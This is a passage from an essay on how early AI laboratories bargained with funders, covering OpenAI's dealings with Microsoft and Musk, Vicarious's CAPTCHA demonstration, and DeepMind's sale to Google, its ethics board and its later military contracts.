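Microsoft was harder to persuade. It had already given OpenAI a large discount on Azure, its cloud service. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, which draws on emails from Musk's later lawsuit, reports that OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour, instead of the list price of $1.15, for each graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. After the Dota win, Altman asked for computing worth about $300 million at list prices to work on the full game. Microsoft's executives expected to lose about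 $150 million on the deal.

Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox division in return for more support. The division was interested, but would not cover the additional $35 to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted. By January 2018, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was complaining that Microsoft learned nothing from OpenAI that it could use. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was highly sceptical that AGI was near. The marketing staff did not want to promote machines beating humans.

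GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Microsoft turned the request down and OpenAI went to Google for the computing. PC Gamer, however, credits Microsoft with the computing behind the Dota project. Both may be right, since the project had two phases and Scott later testified that OpenAI had left Azure for Google by early 2018.

The Dota win led Musk to seek a new structure for OpenAI but did not persuade Microsoft to pay. Musk already believed that AGI was coming and feared that Google would build it first. Microsoft wanted a benefit for its own business, which a program that played Dota did not offer.

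### Funding in step with results

A month before the Dota win, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an estimate of what AGI would cost. He wrote that "increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results". OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 to $6 million to run for a year. Hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially each year, but he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

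Sutskever reasoned that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, so the speed of their computers limits the size of the models they can try. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster each year for four or five years.

If spending on hardware started at $12 million and tripled every year, the total would pass $10 billion in the seventh year. Actual spending has been far higher. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by that June, GeekWire reported. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but even a tenth of it would equal Sutskever's whole estimate.

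His forecasts of results were uneven too. The Dota win came about a month later than he had told Musk to expect. But he wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, and that OpenAI would solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017. Neither happened. A founder who ties funding to deadlines needs to know which results depend mainly on engineering.

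Sutskever was right that success would make the project more expensive, and this can cancel the benefit of a higher share price. The founders' dilution depends on the size of the next round relative to the new valuation. In the worked example, the successful experiment increased the valuation fivefold and the second round still raised $80 million. If the experiment showed that the project needed $200 million instead, the founders would keep 53.3%. If it needed $400 million, they would keep 40%, the same share as after a failed experiment.

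In 2017, Altman requested $300 million for OpenAI, five times the list value of all the computing in its previous Microsoft deal, which covered three years. Brockman reported a "very large appetite" for investment among the people he and Sutskever had approached, but OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares whose price could rise.

### Language models and Microsoft

OpenAI's next important result was GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. It learned to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange that later became court evidence, Nadella and Scott (2019) discussed why Microsoft should invest. Scott admitted he had been wrong to dismiss the AI laboratories while they competed at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate".

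When Microsoft tried to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, it needed about six months to train it, even though Google had published the design. This was stronger evidence than any OpenAI presentation because Microsoft's own engineers had discovered how far behind they were. Google's results were therefore a large part of what persuaded Microsoft.

In June 2019, Scott and Microsoft's finance chief asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. They argued that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. Language was also close to Microsoft's business in office software and search.

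OpenAI had no sales to show. Altman told an audience that spring that it had never made any revenue and had no plans to, according to Merchant, a technology journalist. Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, expected the company to "burn this billion dollars", Nadella recalled in an interview described in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The investment paid for a computer with 10,000 GPUs, twice the number Sutskever had requested two years earlier. According to The New Yorker, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more.

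GPT-3 helped OpenAI get that money, but it doesn't seem to have improved the terms much. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" to make the partnership a commercial success for Microsoft. OpenAI needed more computing, and its 2019 agreement had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. A research result strengthens a lab's negotiating position most when several funders can compete to finance its next work.

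At a 2022 dinner with OpenAI's leaders, Gates said he would remain sceptical until a model passed a test that required critical thinking, such as an advanced high school biology exam. Five months later, Brockman gave GPT-4 a test of 60 biology questions, and it got one wrong, according to The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*. Because Gates had named the test, he could not easily suspect OpenAI of choosing one that suited its model. Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment in January 2023, although by then ChatGPT had also shown that the public wanted the technology.

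### What demonstrations cost

A laboratory that needs to impress people soon will choose different work from one that can wait. In February 2016, Musk told Sutskever that OpenAI should achieve something significant within six to nine months to show that it was "for real". Sutskever replied that the team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that changing the field would take longer and be harder and riskier. If five of a laboratory's twenty researchers spend nine months preparing a demonstration, the harder project loses almost four person-years of work.

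A demonstration can also hide weaknesses that researchers need to understand. By July 2017, OpenAI's Dota program had beaten its best test player, but opponents could still defeat it by playing strangely. A match against a champion would probably not reveal this weakness, since champions usually play well.

The laboratory learned to run very large experiments through its Dota work. Scott's email suggests that the infrastructure from that work made the later language models possible. A founder can favor demonstrations that produce tools or data the main project needs, even if outsiders find them slightly less exciting.

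Published results also help competitors. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018. Four months later, Google's researchers reported better scores with BERT, and they had built one version at the same size as GPT to compare the two directly. Publishing brought OpenAI attention, but it also showed a much richer rival that the approach worked.

Private demonstrations carry a similar risk if the funder might compete, as Texas Instruments did after it invested in LMI. Altman's offer to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox would have given away something OpenAI could have sold later. It is safer for the laboratory to run the system on the funder's own test questions without handing over the code. A funder who wants to know why the system works will need to see more, but the laboratory can wait to show it until they have agreed on a price and the funder has signed a confidentiality agreement.

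### Vicarious

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010. George had earlier helped found Numenta, and Vicarious, like Numenta, took its ideas from the structure of the neocortex. In October 2013, the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites displayed to distinguish people from programs. In Business Insider's *Tiny Startup Vicarious Is Creating A Human-like Brain*, Phoenix said the company chose this test because its designers meant it to be impossible for computers.

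The announcement probably helped Vicarious raise money, though it already had some backers. WeLiveSecurity (2014) reported an investment by Mark Zuckerberg five months later. By the start of 2015, Vicarious had raised $70 million from investors who also included Musk, according to Fortune (2015). In 2017, a further $50 million round that included Vinod Khosla brought the total to about $138 million.

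Solving CAPTCHAs turned out to be weak evidence of general intelligence, though investors might have assumed that only a humanlike mind could pass a test designed to exclude machines. In April 2014, Google reported that an ordinary neural network built to read distorted text could read the hardest examples in Google's own CAPTCHA system with 99.8% accuracy.

In 2017, four years after the announcement, Vicarious's researchers described their method in *Science*. Science Friday reported that it matched or beat the best neural networks with about 5,000 times fewer training images. This was a good result in computer vision, but it did not show that the method would extend to language or planning, or that a larger budget would make it more general. The early version reportedly ran on a laptop, so it was not obviously limited by computing power.

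The company later moved into industrial robots. Vicarious had raised a total of $250 million by the time Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. Most of the staff who moved went to Intrinsic, while George and a small group joined DeepMind. Vicarious had not built the humanlike AI its founders had described to investors.

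Investors could have asked Vicarious early on to attempt a second task it had not prepared for, with little time to adapt its software. DeepMind's Atari program was more convincing partly because it played seven games. Failure on a new task would have given investors a reason to provide $10 million for more tests before committing the rest, even though it would not have proved the theory wrong.

### What persuades funders in 2026

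Winning a game or passing a school exam would now raise little money by itself, because publicly available models already do well on such exams. A new laboratory has to show that it can do something the leading models cannot, or that it can match them with much less data or computing. Flapping Airplanes has raised money by promising to use less data or computing, though its investors are still relying largely on the team.

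Evidence that a method improves with scale is more persuasive than a single impressive result. Nvidia saw SSI's research in private before investing, so outsiders cannot check how good the evidence was. Nvidia also gains when a laboratory buys more chips, so its investment is weaker evidence of the research's quality than an investment from a funder with nothing to sell.

A founder can strengthen this kind of evidence by predicting a result in advance. In the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in compute cut a system's errors by a fifth, the next such increase should lower its error rate from 25.6% to about 20.5%. If the founder gives investors that figure before the run and the result is close, the investors have some basis for estimating how much a further increase would help. This works only if the test questions stay out of the training data and the errors matter for something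 people would pay for or the mission requires.

Once a laboratory has a product, funders look at revenue as well. OpenAI's staff had a revenue target of $100 million for 2022, and Altman told them that Microsoft's next investment depended on it. A revenue target is easier to verify than progress towards AGI, but it shifts effort towards sales. A founder who accepts one should calculate how much computing and staff time it will take from research.

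The standard also depends on who else is raising money. Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that advises startups, reports that ten companies received more than half of all venture capital in 2025. A laboratory outside that group could reach its milestone and still lose investors to a larger rival, so it may need to raise more than the next experiment costs. In the worked example, raising $40 million in the first round instead of $20 million would leave the founders with 66.7% instead of 80%, but it would pay for a second attempt if the first experiment failed.

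## Selling to a large company on conditions: DeepMind and Google

A venture that doubts it can raise its next round can sell the whole company and try to write its safeguards into the sale contract. The buyer gets every share and vote, and the founders get a steady budget and a set of promises. DeepMind's founders chose this when they sold to Google in January 2014, then spent about six years trying to regain some of their independence.

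The fullest account of the talks is Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, part of which appeared in the magazine Colossus. Mallaby interviewed Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder and chief executive, for more than thirty hours, according to a summary of the book on tianpan.co (*The Infinity Machine*, 2026), so the account may reflect the founders' view more fully than Google's.

### Funding and ownership before the sale

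In August 2010 Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk about AGI at a conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. Hodson (2019) writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly for the chance to talk to Thiel for a minute. Hassabis founded DeepMind in London that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The company raised about £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

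Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to invest while it stayed in London. The table shows who owned DeepMind when Google bought it. The share counts come from company filings described in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, and the last column assumes a price of $600 million.

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage | Value |
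|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's venture firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Everyone else | 6,371,137 | 38.8% | $233 million |

Thiel's fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three founders together, who owned 30.7%. They may also have held options that the filing did not list. A DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the founders always held a majority on the board. They had therefore kept control of the company with less than a third of its shares.

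By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about Mallaby's book, he had liked DeepMind partly because it was unfashionable, and it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took, and the company's finances grew uncomfortable.

Hodson disagrees that Hassabis had to sell, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, because money that covers the current staff may not cover the growth a founder wants. The games plan also looks weak, since Hassabis had closed his own game studio in 2005 after several of its games sold poorly.

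DeepMind's later accounts show how much capital it would have needed to stay independent. In 2015 it lost £54.3 million, about 27 times its original funding, and spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs. In 2017 it lost £282 million. An independent DeepMind might have grown more slowly, but it would have competed with Google and Facebook for researchers.

### Choosing a buyer

Musk may have drawn Google's attention to DeepMind by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's cofounder. Facebook then offered more money than Google. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

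Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. According to *Book review*, accounts conflict on whether he or Google promised more autonomy, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Musk, without Thiel's support, might have struggled to raise the money.

Press accounts put the price at $400 million (Sifted), $600 million (Hodson) or $650 million (tianpan.co). The founders' 30.7% stake would have been worth about $123 million at the lowest figure and $200 million at the highest. Hodson reports that early investors made a 5,000% return, or 51 times their money, in about three years. Investors who stood to make that much had little reason to risk the sale by demanding stricter safeguards.

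Interest from several buyers put the founders in a strong position to negotiate conditions. Both Google and Facebook wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but it stayed in London. Google agreed to run DeepMind as a separate entity, accept limits on military use of its technology, and set up an ethics board.

### What the contract covered

The ethics board was based on a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hodson learned of it from a person familiar with the sale, who said senior London barristers drafted it and both parties signed it in the year before the acquisition. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the board's control, and Google could not take over that technology on its own. Another source told Hodson that all three founders had seats on the board.

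On paper, this was a stronger protection than most founders get when they sell. It separated control of one asset from ownership of the company, and it applied to the decision the founders cared about most. Hodson's source called it solid legal backing. Outsiders cannot check that description because the text has never been published, but even the reported terms had weaknesses.

The agreement applied to AGI, which did not exist and had no agreed definition, so it lacked the kind of verifiable event that Goldstein calls for in the notes. DeepMind could spend ten years building valuable systems that fell short of AGI, and Google could use all of them without a board decision. Each system could also make the next one easier to build, so by the time someone declared that AGI had arrived, Google might already have most of what it needed.

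The conditions were also difficult to enforce. Once Google owned DeepMind, it could normally replace the directors who would decide whether to enforce DeepMind's side of the contract. Unless the founders or an outside body could sue in their own names, Google would control the only party able to enforce its promises.

### The safety board meets

The board met at SpaceX in August 2015, with Musk and LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman among the guests. Hassabis came to regard their presence as a disaster. According to Mallaby, they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had learned against him by backing OpenAI, a rival that opened that December.

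Musk had an obvious conflict of interest. He had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and resented losing to Google. The founders presumably invited him onto the safety board because he knew the subject and worried about its dangers, but those qualities and his fortune also put him in a good position to start a competitor. A safety board needs to see sensitive research, so its members should agree in advance not to fund rivals.

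The board seems to have done little after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes a timeline by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, according to which the board met once, informally, in 2015 before Google and DeepMind effectively abandoned it. In 2019, Hodson still described the underlying agreement as binding. The agreement could have remained in force after the board stopped meeting, particularly if its terms required no meeting until AGI arrived.

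### A plan for a nine-member board

Google reorganised in 2015 under a parent company, Alphabet, which made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate business. Mallaby describes a plan for a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members voted as opposing blocs, either side would need at least two of the independents to win.

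Such a board would have been a large improvement on the ethics board, because it would have governed the whole company instead of one future technology. But DeepMind would still have depended on Alphabet for money and computers, and a board can refuse a request from its main funder only if the company can survive a cut in funding. The choice of independent members would also have mattered, since two who consistently sided with Alphabet would have given it control.

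The founders therefore looked for outside money so that they would have an alternative if the talks with Google failed. According to Mallaby, they sought $5 billion in pledges, and Hoffman offered $1 billion.

The $5 billion was a large sum but might not have lasted long. DeepMind lost around $367 million in 2017, at about $1.30 to the pound. If losses had stayed at that level, $5 billion would have covered more than 13 years. If they had doubled every year from there, they would have totaled about $5.5 billion over four years, and the money would have run out in the fourth. DeepMind's losses had grown more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017.

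The pledges also could not buy DeepMind's code or existing systems, which Google already owned. A new company would have had to start without them and persuade staff to leave. The $5 billion could have been much more useful in a friendly separation than as backing for a threat to leave without Alphabet's consent.

### The term sheet and the end of the talks

In 2018 the two sides negotiated a term sheet, which Mallaby says provided for $15 billion over ten years. That was $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. It would have been an unusually long commitment to a research laboratory with modest income. But the main terms of a term sheet are normally unenforceable until the parties sign a full contract, and the two sides never signed one.

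One reason may have been a shift of power inside Alphabet. Page was sympathetic to DeepMind, and Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. But *Book review* notes that Google's founders were no longer active enough to offset the more immediate priorities of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose relations with Hassabis were tense around 2017. Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet in December 2019. Relying on one friendly executive to keep a promise carries the same risk as relying on a patron for donations.

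Google had already shown with DeepMind Health how quickly it could absorb part of the laboratory. Suleyman ran this division, which built software to warn hospital doctors when patients were deteriorating. In 2016 he promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that patient data would not go into other Google products.

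The health division had its own panel of outside reviewers. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, one member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a company director, and Suleyman scoffed. Bracken resigned in December 2017. DeepMind said it did not remember the incident, and the panel's chair argued that members' freedom to speak publicly gave them real influence. If the story is right, Suleyman was denying his own overseers the sort of authority he and his cofounders wanted over Google.

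Talks about autonomy for the whole laboratory continued until April 2021, when DeepMind told staff that Google had called them off, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that the options had included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

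The founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that a nonprofit structure did not make sense after the money it had put in, according to reporting quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. That answer was predictable by then, because each year that Google covered DeepMind's losses gave it another reason to refuse. The founders' case therefore grew weaker while they negotiated.

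In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group. Hassabis became head of a much larger organisation, but the separate company that the 2014 terms had been meant to protect in practice no longer existed.

### Why the bargaining power ran out

Before the sale, the founders could withhold the whole company. If Google refused their terms, Facebook might get DeepMind, including its people and all its code. After the sale, Google owned the technology and was the only shareholder, so the founders could withhold only their own work and that of anyone loyal to them.

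Employees' loyalty to Hassabis still gave DeepMind some leverage. Hodson found that many felt closer to him than to Google, and argued that Google would rather keep them at arm's length than see them join Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes, such as its 2016 defeat of a world champion at the board game Go, also brought Google favourable publicity. Both gave Google reasons to treat the founders well, though doing so was easier than letting them go.

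The staff were also hard to move, partly because of DeepMind's restrictive employment contracts. The founders and early employees had earn-outs, payments from the sale that depended on them staying for a set time. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years. Hodson doubted that money would keep Hassabis from leaving, but Hassabis would have needed to take many colleagues with him, and not all of them could ignore the money.

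Each success made DeepMind more valuable to Google, but it also increased what Google would lose if the founders left. To see when this helps Google, suppose that granting independence would cost it 40% of DeepMind's value (an invented figure), and that Google compares this with what it would lose if the founders and their closest colleagues left.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Value of DeepMind to Google | $1 billion | $20 billion |
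| Part of the value lost if the founders leave | 60% | 20% |
| Loss if they leave | $0.6 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of granting independence | $0.4 billion | $8 billion |
| Google's cheaper choice | Grant it | Refuse it |

If the founders still accounted for 60% of the value in the later column, their departure would cost $12 billion, and Google would still do better to grant independence. The founders' position weakens because the laboratory comes to depend less on them, not because it is worth more. DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people at the sale to more than 500 within a few years, and Google Brain gave Google a second group with similar skills.

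Google's view of AI probably mattered as well. A company that sees an AI laboratory as an interesting research project gives up little by making it independent, but it gives up much more once it expects the technology to run its search engine and cloud business. In the early column, raising the cost of independence from 40% to 70% of DeepMind's value would be enough to make Google refuse, even though the founders were still essential.

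These changes help explain why the founders came closest to a deal in 2018 and got nothing in 2021, but they do not prove that a deal was ever likely. Alphabet executives may have kept talking because it took little effort and kept the founders at work. To DeepMind, this would have looked much the same as sincere negotiation.

### Did they ask too late?

Hassabis eventually decided that the effort spent on what he called "the trustless negotiation" had been misdirected, and he chose to put that energy into building trust with Google instead. Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." On this view, a founder has more influence as a valued insider than as the other party to a contract.

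There is a reasonable case for this. No contract written in 2014 could have listed the decisions Google would face a decade later. Hassabis kept his laboratory well funded, and it made important scientific discoveries, including the work on protein structures that won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. After the merger he ran all of Google's main AI research, which gave him a say in far more than DeepMind's own work. An independent DeepMind might have run out of money.

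Suleyman seems to have kept more faith in legal structures. *Book review* describes him as the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics board. His 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, describes the attempt to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with independent trustees. He later cofounded Inflection as a public benefit corporation, but Microsoft was still able to hire him and most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

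The opposing view is that the founders were right to want an independent board and guaranteed funding but asked for them too late. They had already sold every share, so Google had little to lose by refusing. In 2013 they had a higher offer from Facebook and held a majority on DeepMind's board, so they could have declined to sell if Google had refused a nine-member board.

Staying independent or getting better terms from Google would have been harder for DeepMind than it looks in hindsight. *Book review* cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could have raised enough money, though with difficulty. But both raised most of their money years later, after AI had become far more valuable to investors. In 2013 DeepMind's largest investor had just declined to put in more. Google might also have refused to accept independent directors, leaving the founders to choose between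 a weaker contract and a buyer they trusted less.

Still, the failure of the later talks is poor evidence against governance structures in general, because DeepMind never had the structure its founders wanted. Google was free to end the talks, as one would expect when a venture relies on trust. Trust and contracts can also work together, since a founder with a good relationship to the buyer may get better terms, and clear terms can preserve the relationship when new executives take over.

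In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to influence the larger course of AI, so the move may have been entirely his choice, but as chairman of a subsidiary he has only the influence that Alphabet allows.

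The same month, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs unit, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the research. A contract could have required DeepMind's consent for such a transfer.

### What became of the military limits

The limits on military use outlasted the ethics board by some years. In 2018 Google published AI principles that excluded weapons and surveillance. That year Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, then a senior Google researcher, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention.

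Google dropped the exclusions from its principles in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Early in 2026 the US Department of War pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic refused to give up its limits. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to persuade Google to refuse as well, and describes the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military work. He sent it to Hassabis, who told him to pass it to two senior policy staff. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Google signed at the end of April, and Turner then resigned. In his view, Google's contract had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and was weaker than OpenAI's.

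On 1 May the department named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). More departures followed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over existing military contracts. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had left or were leaving over military use of AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

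Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. Turner replies that this is inconsistent with Hassabis's part in removing the weapons exclusion. Turner is a party to the dispute and acknowledges that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations, but the published principles support him on this point. Mowshowitz goes further and says Google broke the promises it made to acquire DeepMind.

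It is harder to say whether Google broke a contract. The 2014 limits may have covered only DeepMind's own technology, or may have lapsed in later agreements. The merger also made a limit on DeepMind's technology alone difficult to apply. Google's current models come from the work of both laboratories, so someone would have to decide which parts of a model count as DeepMind's.

Turner had hoped that a few irreplaceable researchers could stop the deal by threatening to leave. Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, although Pichai tried repeatedly to keep him and his colleagues. Google invested in the new company and became its cloud provider. Nothing public links Dean's departure to the military contract. A researcher of his standing can evidently get good terms for leaving, but there is no sign that his value to Google changed what it sold to the government.

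### What a seller could fix before signing

A seller in DeepMind's position could start by tying the contract's conditions to observable events instead of AGI. A contract can require a board decision before the first military sale, before any transfer of technology to another division, and whenever a system passes a named test. It can also require the board to meet twice a year, so that it still exists when it is needed, even after periods with no urgent business. Missing two meetings in a row could count as a breach.

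The contract should name the board's first members, specify who chooses their successors and bar members from investing in competitors. Google should not be able to fill vacancies with its own executives. Since outside experts may be busy or ill-informed, the board would also need a small staff, a budget and the right to see unpublished results.

Someone outside the buyer must be able to enforce these conditions. One way is to give an independent trust a single special share in the laboratory, with no claim on profits but a veto over specified actions. English law allows a company to attach such rights to one share and generally protects them from removal without the holder's consent. The veto has to cover transfers of staff and technology, or the buyer can leave the share in place and move the laboratory's work elsewhere, much as Google did with DeepMind's health division.

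Limits on use should apply to any later model that the laboratory's staff help to build. The founders would have needed to settle this while DeepMind's systems were still separate from Google's. A veto held by an outside trust might also help the buyer resist a government's demands, since the buyer's executives could truthfully say that they lacked the power to agree, though the veto would not protect them from retaliation.

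The remedy for a breach should restore some of the seller's bargaining power. A breach could make earn-outs payable at once, so that nobody loses money by leaving, and free staff to join competitors. It could also give the founders a licence to use the technology in a new company. With such terms, the $5 billion in outside pledges would have been a far more serious alternative. A fixed fine would do less, because a sum that looks large at first can become trivial if the technology succeeds.

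Protections like these would probably lower the price, which would cost all the shareholders money. Suppose Google had offered $600 million without them and $500 million with them. The founders, who owned 30.7%, would have lost about $31 million. The other shareholders would have lost $69 million, including $27 million for Founders Fund, which might not have wanted the safeguards. To make up the others' loss, the founders would have had to pay them $69 million from their own $154 million, leaving about $84 million. They could have avoided some of this cost by agreeing with investors in 2010, when the company was worth very little, that any buyer would have to accept the safeguards.

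## Bargaining with one dominant backer: OpenAI from 2015 to 2018

DeepMind's founders sold every share and then tried to win back some independence. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, but it still came to depend on Elon Musk, who supplied most of its early cash and much of its credibility. When the founders decided in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise more money, Musk asked to control it.

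The talks are unusually well documented because Musk later sued. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, combines messages from the court record with others that OpenAI published. Each side chose messages that helped its case, so the record has gaps, but it includes the main terms in Musk's own words.

### The billion-dollar announcement

In June 2015 Altman proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would settle the hard cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman thought whoever ran the research should probably not be one of the five. Musk agreed to everything. By November the plan had changed to a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote.

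Musk had doubts about the legal form even then, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. But his draft of the launch statement described OpenAI as free of any obligation to make financial returns. The Verge concluded from the trial exhibits that he largely drafted OpenAI's mission.

Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. He promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That is roughly $135 million, or about 14% of the $1 billion announced.

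Musk's email, read literally, made him responsible for up to $910 million once the others had given $90 million. But the email set no dates, and OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. The large figure was useful immediately because Musk saw the launch mainly as a way to attract researchers. He also offered to call any wavering recruit.

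Musk had no shares and only one seat on the board, but he had something close to a veto, and his approval mattered even for routine contracts. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Altman had also disliked the promotion clause, and Microsoft was already willing to drop it. OpenAI still asked Musk before going ahead with the revised deal, which either side could end at any time.

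Open Philanthropy's arrangement with OpenAI was more formal than Musk's. In March 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety and expected that influence to matter more than the money. Karnofsky had a vote but could not block decisions alone, and OpenAI knew how much money to expect each year. Musk's donations had no schedule, so he could stop them whenever he disagreed with the other founders.

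By autumn 2017 Musk was complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, according to notes by Brockman quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early donations at $38 million. If all of that had arrived by then and his 70% figure was right, other donors had given about $16 million, and most of their $90 million came later.

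### What the other founders would accept

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed because they expected to need billions of dollars for compute. After OpenAI's Dota win in August, the three men and Altman began negotiating over a for-profit company.

Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, sent him a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. They wanted to know how much time he would spend on the company. They would give him more control only if he gave the company more time, and would accept less of his time if he had less control. They feared that he would make poor decisions if he was too busy to learn the relevant facts. They also wanted a way to overrule him if everyone else disagreed with him about the company's direction.

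The only demand Zilis described as non-negotiable was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI, with an agreement guaranteeing that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the founders. With that guarantee, she thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control at the start if he worked on the company for five to ten hours a week.

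The main disagreement was over how Musk's control would end. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a guarantee that did not depend on his later consent. Musk called the summary "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

### Musk's terms

The talks continued anyway, and on 4 September Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded fairly firm about owning 50 to 60% of the shares, roughly three times what investors usually buy in a first round. If Musk had received 55% for $200 million, the low end of the range Zilis suggested for the first raise, the company would have been worth about $364 million including his money.

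Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Altman wanted the post too, and Brockman and Sutskever were uneasy about both men's reasons.

On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board. Holders of the first preferred stock, most of which he would own, would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, and these seats would in practice belong to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The previous proposal had given each side three seats, so the extra seat would give Musk a majority.

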